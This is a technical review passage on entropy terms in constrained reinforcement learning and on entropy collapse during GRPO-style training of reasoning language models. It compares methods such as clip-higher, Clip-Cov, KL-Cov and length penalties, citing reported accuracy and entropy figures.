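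OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the developers of a library of safe-learning algorithms, reports that the cost of PPO with an automatically adjusted Lagrange multiplier often swings widely around the limit. It attributes this familiar problem to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. A policy that ends training within the limit may therefore have far exceeded it in many earlier episodes.

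Direct tests of the entropy term are rarer. Yu and colleagues ran a comparison on navigation tasks, where counting future entropy could make a safety limit harder to meet. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) removed the entropy term from the part of the objective that enforces constraints, and the resulting method was very competitive at avoiding violations. The paper attributes this to the policy matching the demonstrated behaviour more closely, which makes it less able to generalise beyond the examples.

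None of these benchmark studies varies both the entropy weight and the cost limit while reporting return, violations and policy entropy. Massiani and colleagues come closest. They recorded return, entropy and success at ten temperatures on two robots, but used only one penalty for each robot. They varied both the temperature and the penalty only on the cliff grid. The benchmark evidence therefore does not show how much entropy a robot's policy retains as its cost limit tightens, or whether a higher temperature would preserve more of it without extra violations.

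### Covering many states within a limit

A designer may want an agent to explore an environment safely before it has a task. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) maximises the entropy of the states the agent visits while limiting its total safety cost over an episode. It estimates that entropy from the distance between each visited state and its nearest neighbours, since widely spaced states indicate broad coverage. The algorithm shifts emphasis between safety and exploration depending on whether the agent currently meets the limit. In their experiments, agents that had explored this way learned later tasks more safely and from less experience.

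Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, replace the multiplier with a penalty on the square of the excess cost. With d(s, a) for the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s, the objective is

−Σ d(s, a) ln d(s, a) − ρ [max(0, average cost − limit)]²,

where ρ is the strength of the penalty. Each round of training estimates d from a batch of runs and then updates the policy as if the reward were

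−ln d(s, a) − 2ρ × (current excess) × c(s, a).

Rare state–action pairs therefore receive more reward, and costly ones receive less only while the policy exceeds the cost limit. The quantity 2ρ × (current excess) acts as the penalty weight λ and falls to zero once the policy complies.

This prevents the delivery robot from staying at the depot, as it did when each near miss carried a penalty of 100. With ρ = 100 and a limit of 0.25 near misses per trip, a squared penalty would leave the robot averaging 0.255, and its return would be close to the best the limit permits. The excess remains because the penalty has zero slope at the limit. To halve it, the designer has to double ρ.

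Wolf and colleagues also found, in a grid task, that once the penalty was strong enough to enforce the limit, strengthening it further hardly changed the final entropy but slowed training. Training converged in about 2,200 rounds with the weakest penalty they tried and about 10,000 with the strongest. In a task with a pole on a moving cart, penalties from 10 to 200 gave average entropies between 787 and 826, with standard deviations above 200.

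They also compared the method with one that uses a multiplier, testing saved policies from the end of training. On the grid, 97 per cent of their policies exceeded the limit by no more than 0.1, against 65 per cent for the multiplier method. On the cart task, the figures were 97 and 70 per cent. Their agent also kept the pole swung up for more than 60 steps with 86 per cent of the saved policies, against 42 per cent for the multiplier method, so its safety did not come from moving less.

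A third test limited the agent's KL divergence from a reference agent that always headed for the centre of an arena. With a looser limit, the agent covered the arena more evenly. A KL penalty creates the same trade-off between diversity and closeness to a reference in language models, but here diversity was measured by the places the agent visited.

These experiments show that wide coverage is possible under a cost limit, but coverage is the only objective here, so no task reward competes with it. Wolf and colleagues maximise the entropy of state–action pairs, which is the entropy of the states visited plus the average policy entropy in those states. A high total could therefore come from visiting more states, from acting more randomly in each, or from both.

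### Entropy inside a set of allowed actions

If the designer can specify forbidden actions in advance, the agent does not need to learn them from penalties. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates a learner, which proposes actions, from a guardian, which replaces any forbidden proposal with the nearest allowed action. When the critic estimates future value, the program sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero, rescales the others, and takes the entropy of the result. Forbidden actions then add nothing to the entropy term, so a higher temperature cannot make them more valuable through that term.

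The two corrections can produce different policies. At a temperature of 1, the delivery robot proposes the shortcut on 55.1 per cent of trips and each of the two aisles on 22.4 per cent. If the designer bans the shortcut, rescaling makes the robot choose each aisle equally often, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the guardian instead replaces the shortcut with the left aisle as the nearest substitute, the robot takes that aisle on 78 per cent of trips, and the entropy is 0.53 nats. The critic would then overestimate how varied the robot's behaviour is.

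The separation is also incomplete because the learner's update still rewards randomness over all actions, including forbidden ones, so some of its entropy may disappear when the guardian intervenes. The printed formula for the critic subtracts the entropy where the soft Bellman equation adds it. This is probably a misprint, because the stated objective rewards entropy.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on Atari games, where it also learned from stored data. On five games, it scored higher than a Lagrangian method, a classifier that blocks unsafe actions, and a mask that changes only the executed actions. In BankHeist, for example, it scored 1,346, while the Lagrangian method scored 846. It also visited a wider and more even range of states than these alternatives, and came close to an agent with no safety mechanism.

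Correcting the critic mattered about as much as blocking the actions. In Qbert, the score fell from 17,464 to 13,478 when the researchers kept the guardian but removed the correction to the critic, and to 13,867 when they removed the guardian altogether. They did not test the method without its entropy term, so the improvement in coverage may come from better value estimates rather than from entropy within the allowed set.

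The safety guarantee covers only what the designer's rule forbids. In Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, more than twice that of the best alternative. If the guardian was active in this test, the rule must have missed some violations. A rule also has to forbid every unviable action, not only those that cause immediate harm.

*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing entropy within an allowed set. It trains a generative model to turn the policy's raw output into an action that very likely satisfies the constraints, and combines it with SAC. Without the entropy term, the agent struggled to learn in every environment and violated the constraints more often in all but one. This term penalises or rewards the squared size of the raw output, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of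 an ordinary entropy bonus, but it shows that removing an entropy term can increase violations when most of the policy's random choices already lead to allowed actions.

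## Entropy collapse in language-model training

An entropy term is fairly safe when most of an agent's random choices lead to allowed actions. A language model, however, chooses each token from as many as 150,000, and nearly all of them would spoil the answer. But training on reward alone can push the model's entropy close to zero within a few hundred updates. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to preserve some randomness without the standard entropy bonus, and they disagree about how much a model needs.

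### How GRPO trains a model

Most of this research uses RLVR, in which a program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a version of PPO that compares answers to the same question instead of training a critic. Each round has four steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers to each question, often eight.
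2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A, which every token in the answer shares.
4. The program updates the model, usually several times, to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If seven are correct, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

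After the first update in step 4, the model is no longer the one that wrote the answers. GRPO therefore computes the ratio w of each token's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" keeps w within the given range and ε is usually 0.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as before. A token with a negative advantage stops once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

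### How quickly entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance, and the first 800 accounted for 94 and 93 per cent respectively.

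They found that a simple curve described the relation between a model's entropy H and its performance R on test problems:

R = b − a exp(H).

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. On this curve, performance rises linearly as that number falls, and reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues used the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models to predict performance over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

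Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains performance by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left. The curve they fit between entropy and performance does not establish this on its own. Performance rises and entropy falls during the same runs, so a smooth curve can connect them even if something else limits performance. They also acknowledge that work with other models and data has found different patterns.

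Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the claim more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that kept its entropy near the starting value of 0.37 nats. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose to 34.0 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent for the model whose entropy collapsed.

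### The covariance account

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with a calculation for a softmax policy in one state, adapted from earlier work by Jiacai Liu. Suppose an update changes the logit of each token a by a small amount Δz(a). The derivative of entropy with respect to that logit is −π(a)[ln π(a) + H], so to a first approximation

ΔH ≈ −Σₐ π(a) [ln π(a) + H] Δz(a).

The average of ln π(a) under the policy is −H. The term in brackets is therefore the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability, and the whole sum is a covariance:

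ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a)).

Policy gradient with step size η changes each logit by ηπ(a)A(a), which gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a)A(a)).

Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and rises when unlikely tokens do. Suppose a model chooses one token 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, so its entropy is 0.50 nats. If only the likely token leads to a correct answer, an update with η = 1 lowers entropy to 0.43 nats. If only the unlikely token leads to a correct answer, an update with the same η raises entropy to 0.57 nats.

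A pretrained model tends to prefer tokens that lead to correct answers, so the covariance starts positive. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was largest early on, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive throughout. It was also larger for easy questions than for hard ones. A tiny share of tokens had by far the largest effect. At the first step, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens by covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

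The derivation assumes that every token in every state has its own logit, but in a neural network an update for one token also changes the logits of others. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general formula that includes these interactions. It reduces to much the same result when the interactions are negligible.

Jin and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. The model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding a correct answer makes those tokens even more likely, while penalising a wrong answer spreads probability to alternatives. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages, compared with 0.88 nats when they used only tokens with non-positive advantages.

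Details of the training program can make entropy fall faster. Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs ended with entropies of 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018 nats when using one, two and four updates per batch of answers, respectively. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy also falls because common programs round log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before computing the ratio w. Taking the exponential turns rounding errors in either direction into an upward bias on average, so tokens gaining probability reach the upper limit too soon and tokens losing it reach the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce entropy. Computing the ratio at full precision avoids them, whereas an entropy bonus would only partly compensate.

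### Why a plain entropy bonus is fragile

To see how vocabulary size affects an entropy term, suppose that in some state one token has a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0. The table shows how often the best policy at temperature α chooses a token with a value of 0.

| α | 4 possible actions | 150,000 possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 0.06 | under 0.01% | 0.9% |
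| 0.07 | under 0.01% | 8.6% |
| 0.08 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 0.10 | 0.01% | 87% |

With a large vocabulary, doubling the temperature takes the policy from almost always right to almost always wrong. (These temperatures are not comparable with the coefficients in the experiments below, since GRPO rescales its advantages and training stops before the policy reaches its optimum.)

Even rare mistakes add up over a long answer. If the model picks a meaningless token once in 10,000 choices, 26 per cent of 3,000-token answers and 55 per cent of 8,000-token answers contain at least one. *TRE* (2026) argues that this is why the standard entropy bonus fails in language models. The bonus moves probability to the many invalid tokens as well as to plausible alternatives, and a single error can invalidate all the reasoning after it.

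*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) states that the gradient of entropy contains the factor 1 + ln π(a), which is largest in magnitude for the rarest tokens. The gradient also multiplies this factor by the token's probability, so the effect on each rare token is tiny, but there are more than 100,000 such tokens. The same paper reports that an entropy bonus can drive a model to a uniform distribution.

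Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for the entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than the other baselines. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilised entropy but reduced performance. The optimal policy under this penalty keeps the original model's relative probabilities for equally good answers.

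Other groups have had better results. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, from 45.5 to 47.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 44.8 to 48.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain, from 30.3 to 31.1 per cent, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

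But the extra entropy did not give Xu and colleagues' model a wider range of correct solutions. They measured *pass@32*, the share of problems solved by at least one of 32 sampled answers. On AIME 2024, it was 59.8 per cent with GRPO and 50.1 per cent with the bonus. It was also lower with the bonus on the three other benchmarks. After about 400 steps, entropy and answer length surged. They evaluated each method at its best checkpoint, so the accuracy figures exclude any damage from later training.

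A small entropy bonus may still help with calibration. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between the two. Entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced this effect, while a negative coefficient, which rewards certainty, made it worse. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have achieved strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, and concludes that their importance depends heavily on context.

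Lei and Baehr (2026), in *A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning*, compare an entropy bonus with methods that act only on tokens with high covariance. They show that a bonus biases every token's update while it is in use, so training settles on a policy that is suboptimal for reward. Covariance-based methods affect few tokens, and their bias disappears as their strength falls to zero. However, an entropy bonus also stops changing the objective if its coefficient falls to zero, so part of this advantage comes from the schedule. The bias is also desirable if the aim is to keep several good answers in use after training.

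### Controls that change selected updates

The simplest alternative is to change the clipping limits and leave the reward as it is. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, raises the upper limit on w from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8, a change known as *clip-higher*. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing once its probability reaches 0.012 under the usual limit, or 0.0128 under DAPO's. The change therefore helps unlikely tokens that turn out well, which are the ones that raise entropy.

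Measurements support this explanation. Xu and colleagues found that updates blocked at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those blocked at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that both limits affected entropy with random rewards as well as real ones, so clipping can reduce entropy even when the rewards contain nothing to learn.

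Clip-higher sets no target for entropy, so entropy can drift. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, entropy ended at 0.54 nats, well above its starting value. Cui and colleagues found that clip-higher helped early on but later became unstable, and performance declined. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) instead varies the clipping limits during training, for example to raise entropy first and lower it later.

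Cui and colleagues' two methods use the covariance to choose which tokens to restrict. For each token in a batch, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above average. *Clip-Cov* randomly selects about two in every 10,000 tokens from those with a high product and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* keeps the tokens with the highest products in the update but penalises changes in their probabilities. Although both methods affect very few tokens, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where ordinary GRPO plateaued.

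Clip-higher and Clip-Cov do not always keep training stable. *What Broke & Why* follows a model through five versions as it learns to use a search engine. Its entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. In the fourth, clip-higher alone was not enough to keep training stable. In the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, entropy still oscillated, but the swings became smaller.

Jin and colleagues identified tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of collapse, so their *Positive-Advantage Reweighting* reduces the influence of these tokens. In one version, the tokens' weight starts at zero. At each step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is at or above the target of 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 if entropy is below it, staying between 0 and 1. This keeps entropy near the target without rewarding meaningless tokens.

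### Adaptive targets and balanced updates

Another group of methods keeps the entropy bonus but adjusts its strength, much as SAC adjusts its temperature. Jin and colleagues tested a version that applies the bonus only when entropy is below a threshold. The coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each step below the threshold and shrinks by the same amount at each step above it. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called AER, which sets the target entropy relative to the model's initial entropy and varies the coefficient with the difficulty of the question.

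Yang and colleagues propose PAEC, a method for choosing where to add entropy. It measures entropy only among the most likely tokens at each position, so meaningless tokens do not count. It gives more weight to positions where the leading candidates have similar probabilities, and adds a penalty if the weighted entropy falls too far below its initial level. In one example, the highly weighted positions included words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let", where an argument often changes direction.

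Both parts of PAEC, the position weights and the penalty, contributed to its results. Yang and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem, scored the most common one, and averaged the accuracy over five benchmarks. PAEC scored 41.6 per cent, against 35.5 for GRPO and 37.0 for a uniform bonus. Its score fell to 38.3 without the position weights and to 38.8 without the penalty. Three of the benchmarks appear to be AIME competitions of 30 problems each, so a difference of 6.7 points on one of them is only two problems.

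*On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (OPEFO), the method of Xu and colleagues, adds no entropy term at all. For each batch, the program estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. Let U be the sum of the increases and D the sum of the decreases, both as positive numbers. The program then computes

k = (D − U)/(D + U),

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + k and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − k. If D is 3 and U is 1, k is 0.5, and both sums become 1.5. The expected change in entropy is then zero. Since this aims to keep entropy where it is, it would not restore entropy that the model had already lost.

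*EntroPIC* (2025) aims for a set entropy level. It adjusts the weights of correct and incorrect samples according to the current and accumulated gaps from that target. Petrenko and colleagues propose two other adaptive methods. REPO changes the advantages, and ADAPO changes the clipping limits.

### What the controlled comparisons show

Jin and colleagues trained the same model with many of these methods. The table shows average results on five mathematics benchmarks, with four updates per batch unless stated otherwise.

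| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.20 | 0.197 | 43.0% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.7% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, target 0.20 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
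| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Final entropy differs by a factor of about 60, but average accuracy varies by less than four points and shows no clear trend. GRPO ended with almost no entropy and did slightly better than clip-higher, which had 30 times as much.

On pass@64, by contrast, the four variants in the study that ended below 0.02 nats scored between 67.7 and 71.3 per cent, and the ten that ended above 0.1 nats scored between 72.0 and 75.8 per cent. In this experiment, very low entropy hardly affected how often a typical answer was right, but it was associated with the model solving fewer problems when given 64 attempts. Above 0.1 nats, more entropy brought no consistent improvement.

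Entropy control does better in other comparisons. The next table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary GRPO in the same study. The benchmarks differ between studies.

| Method | Cui and colleagues, 7B model | Cui and colleagues, 32B model | Jin and colleagues, 7B model | Xu and colleagues, 7B model | Yang and colleagues, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
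| Fixed entropy bonus | – | – | – | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| Clip-higher | +0.2 | +1.4 | −1.0 | +4.3 | – |
| Clip-Cov | +1.8 | +4.5 | 0.0 | +5.2 | +1.3 |
| KL-Cov | +2.0 | +6.4 | −1.5 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| Adaptive bonus | – | – | −1.9 to +0.4 | – | +2.4 |

(Yang and colleagues print an average of 32.4 per cent for the adaptive method, AER, but its five scores average 32.7, which is the figure used here. That is level with PAEC, which still does better in majority voting and, on the two benchmarks for which Yang and colleagues report it, in pass@k.)

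The gain from entropy controls may depend on how well the GRPO baseline was working. Xu and colleagues' baseline made eight updates per batch. When they made a single update on fresh answers, with a higher learning rate, average accuracy rose from 45.5 to 50.1 per cent, although entropy still collapsed. This gain was larger than the one from clip-higher and almost as large as the one from Clip-Cov. Entropy controls may therefore help in such comparisons partly by repairing the damage from reusing old answers. Petrenko and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their methods helped training with reused answers catch up with training on fresh ones.

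OPEFO raised the average further, to 52.4 per cent. It is unclear how much of this comes from adjusting k in every batch, because the experiment meant to isolate that effect lists GRPO with a single update at 45.5 per cent, but the main comparison gives that figure for GRPO with eight updates.

### Collapse or ordinary convergence

Some loss of entropy is a normal result of learning. A model that has learned which of two methods works should stop choosing between them at random, and the covariance formula predicts lower entropy whenever training confirms a correct preference. Cui and colleagues say that a model can safely exploit its confidence early in training, when that confidence is well calibrated. They also found no relation between performance and the level at which their methods held entropy.

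In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), models trained with GTPO lost almost all their entropy early in training but still reached 61.0 per cent on MATH500 with 3 billion parameters and 71.0 per cent with 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, a method designed to prevent entropy collapse, fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Because nearly all answers then failed, most batches gave the model nothing to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had a token to act on.

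Low entropy is harmful when it prevents the model from finding solutions it still needs. If the model uses a successful approach in 5 per cent of its answers, a group of eight answers has a 34 per cent chance of including it at least once. If training on other questions has reduced that share to 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 0.8 per cent, and GRPO can rarely reward the approach. On a question the model already answers correctly every time, the same loss of alternatives does not reduce accuracy.

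This would explain why Petrenko and colleagues found entropy during training more informative than entropy at the end. Runs with low entropy throughout performed worse, whereas runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps performed about equally well. This evidence is correlational, so whatever made some runs lose entropy early could also have made them perform worse. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* proposes switching between raising and lowering entropy during training, depending on how far the distributions of correct and incorrect samples diverge.

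The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on the type of task. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics but also tested it on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where accuracy was higher when entropy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.89 over the course of training. For four of the five mathematics benchmarks, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.09. A designer therefore cannot tell from an entropy curve alone whether a model has collapsed or converged. Accuracy on new problems, pass@k and the share of questions that receive both correct and incorrect answers are more direct measures of which has happened.

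A model that has converged on one task may also need to learn another. Petrenko and colleagues report that models trained with their entropy-preserving methods remained easier to train in new environments. Accuracy on the original task would not measure this benefit.

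## Length penalties on language models as a direct test

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens where a few hundred would do, and developers try to shorten their output by penalising length during training. This provides a cleaner test of how penalties affect entropy than the robot experiments do. Developers can set the penalty to any size, a program checks every answer, and a single run can log entropy, accuracy and length. A failed run wastes only computing time, so researchers can raise the penalty until training breaks down.

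Correct answers normally earn equal rewards in RLVR, so even a tiny length penalty determines which ranks higher. The model can shorten its answers and still vary them if a question has many short solutions, but if there is only one, the penalty concentrates the policy on it.

Logged entropy is usually an average per token, so it can fall when answers get shorter even if the model can still find as many different solutions. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" tend to have high entropy, and short answers contain fewer of them. Pass@k is a better check on whether the model has lost any of those solutions.

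### Raising the penalty under an entropy term

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, on 5,000 mathematics questions. Their method, CEEH, combines a length penalty with extra entropy on hard questions. A question counts as hard if the model's running accuracy on it is below the dataset average.

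The penalty applies only to correct answers. If ℓ is an answer's length and ℓ* is the length of the shortest correct answer so far to the same question, a correct answer earns

1 − λ(ℓ − ℓ*)/ℓ*.

With λ = 0.1 and a shortest answer of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.95. The program switches the penalty off when the model's accuracy on the question is no higher than its running accuracy, and a cap is meant to keep correct answers scoring higher than wrong ones.

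Luo and colleagues tried two forms of entropy regularisation. CEEH-ME uses an ordinary entropy bonus, whose coefficient starts at 0.001 for easy questions and 0.005 for hard ones and falls on a cosine schedule. As printed, the schedule turns negative halfway through training and would then reward low entropy. This may be a misprint, since such schedules usually stop at zero. CEEH-EA instead raises the advantage of high-entropy tokens on hard questions, by at most a set fraction of their existing advantage.

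Under both forms, a larger length penalty lowered entropy. With CEEH-ME, entropy rose at first, then fell as the coefficient declined. With CEEH-EA, it stayed fairly stable, then drifted down. The entropy term therefore did not cancel the penalty's effect, as the penalised softmax predicts when few good answers are short. Accuracy nevertheless stayed close to the original model's.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens per answer, AIME 2024 |
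|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 50.6% | 36.7% | 10,382 |
| CEEH-ME, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6,824 |
| CEEH-ME, λ = 0.2 | 91.4% | 51.7% | 36.5% | 6,658 |
| CEEH-EA, λ = 0.1 | 91.7% | 53.5% | 37.1% | 7,543 |
| CEEH-EA, λ = 0.2 | 91.2% | 50.6% | 36.9% | 7,172 |

Doubling the penalty shortened the AIME 2024 answers by only 2 to 5 per cent and removed most of the gain in accuracy. The two settings are too close together to show the penalty at which accuracy would fall sharply.

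Luo and colleagues also trained the model with an existing length penalty and no added entropy. The next table shows average accuracy and length over six benchmarks, and pass@16 for three of them.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | pass@16, MATH500 | pass@16, AIME 2024 | pass@16, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.4% | 6,597 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Length penalty only | 69.8% | 5,778 | 97.0% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
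| CEEH-EA | 71.3% | 4,698 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| CEEH-ME | 71.3% | 4,135 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

The paper concludes that optimising for length alone consistently degrades pass@k, but its figures support a weaker claim. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points. The length-only model solved one fewer question than the original model on AIME 2024 and one fewer of the 500 on MATH500, and it matched the original on three of the six benchmarks. CEEH-ME gained two questions on AIME 2025.

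The two methods also differ in how they penalise length. The length-only method compares an answer's length with the lengths of the other answers in its group, whereas CEEH compares it with the shortest correct answer so far and can switch the penalty off. CEEH's better results could therefore come from its penalty rather than its entropy term. A run with CEEH's penalty and no added entropy would separate the two explanations, but Luo and colleagues do not report one.

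They did vary how much stronger the entropy bonus was on hard questions, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 10 seems to have helped slightly, with average accuracy rising from 56.5 to 57.5 per cent, but answers became about 7 per cent longer. The results for the default multiplier of 5 are identical to those printed elsewhere for CEEH-EA, which has no such multiplier, so it is unclear which version this experiment tested.

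### Recovery without an entropy bonus

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) shortened answers much further in *DLER*, an NVIDIA study, and their list of settings includes no entropy bonus. They used a simple penalty, giving zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers became shorter. They attribute this drop to the training algorithm, and they changed three parts of it.

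Liu and colleagues first changed how advantages are calculated. The cut-off makes rewards noisier, because many answers are cut short before reaching a result. They divided each reward difference by the spread over the whole batch of 512 questions, instead of the spread for that question alone. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around three points higher than with GRPO at a similar length, but entropy still collapsed.

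They traced the collapse to clipping. Only about 1 per cent of tokens hit the clipping limits, but many of these were improbable, high-entropy words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning. Clip-higher raised the upper limit, which let training reinforce these words. Entropy dropped at first but then rose again, even though the 4,000-token cut-off stayed in place.

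The remaining problem was a shortage of useful questions. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because every answer was too long. Later, all 16 got full marks on about 40 per cent of questions, usually with very short answers. *Dynamic sampling* discards both kinds of question and draws new ones. Answers settled at about 2,000 tokens without it, half the permitted length, but when it was used they shortened quickly and then grew again into the available space.

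The complete recipe cut the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter model from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, though on AIME 2024 only from 55.4 to 55.6 per cent. Heavy length pressure therefore need not cause entropy collapse, and training can avoid collapse without an entropy bonus. The runs did include a KL penalty, which contains an entropy term, but its coefficient was only 0.0005. When Liu and colleagues combined the recipe with more elaborate length penalties, these improved either accuracy or length but worsened the other.

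Restoring entropy did not restore all the variety, however. The table shows pass@k on AIME 2024 for several numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Original 7B model | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 83.3% | 75.2% |
| 256 | – | 83.3% |

The gap at 16 attempts is about two and a half questions. On these questions, the DLER model had slightly more high-entropy tokens than the original, so it was at least as random from word to word, but it covered fewer solutions. Some of the lost questions may need more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning, which no entropy term could provide.

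Whether this loss matters depends on how much time and how many tokens are available. Generating 256 short answers in parallel took 85 seconds, while generating 16 long ones took 221 seconds. When Liu and colleagues cut off both models at 4,000 tokens, the DLER model solved more questions at every number of attempts up to 128. A user with limited time would prefer it, even though its range of solutions is narrower.

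### How a tiny penalty can ruin training

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, found that a much weaker penalty can precede a much worse outcome. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per question. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ the number of reasoning tokens, and L the limit of 8,192. Apart from a fixed bonus for correct formatting, the printed reward is

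c + b c(1 − ℓ/L) − q(1 − c)(1 − ℓ/L),

where b is the weight on brevity in correct answers and q is the penalty weight on wrong ones. (The paper calls these α and β.) The researchers kept b at 0.3 and varied q.

| Run | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| q = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| q = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| q = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
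| q = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| q = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers makes collapse very likely. These five runs are weak evidence for that, because if each run had an even chance of collapsing regardless of q, all three runs with a penalty would still collapse one time in eight. Across all their experiments, they report collapse in all eight cases with such a penalty and in one of the six without.

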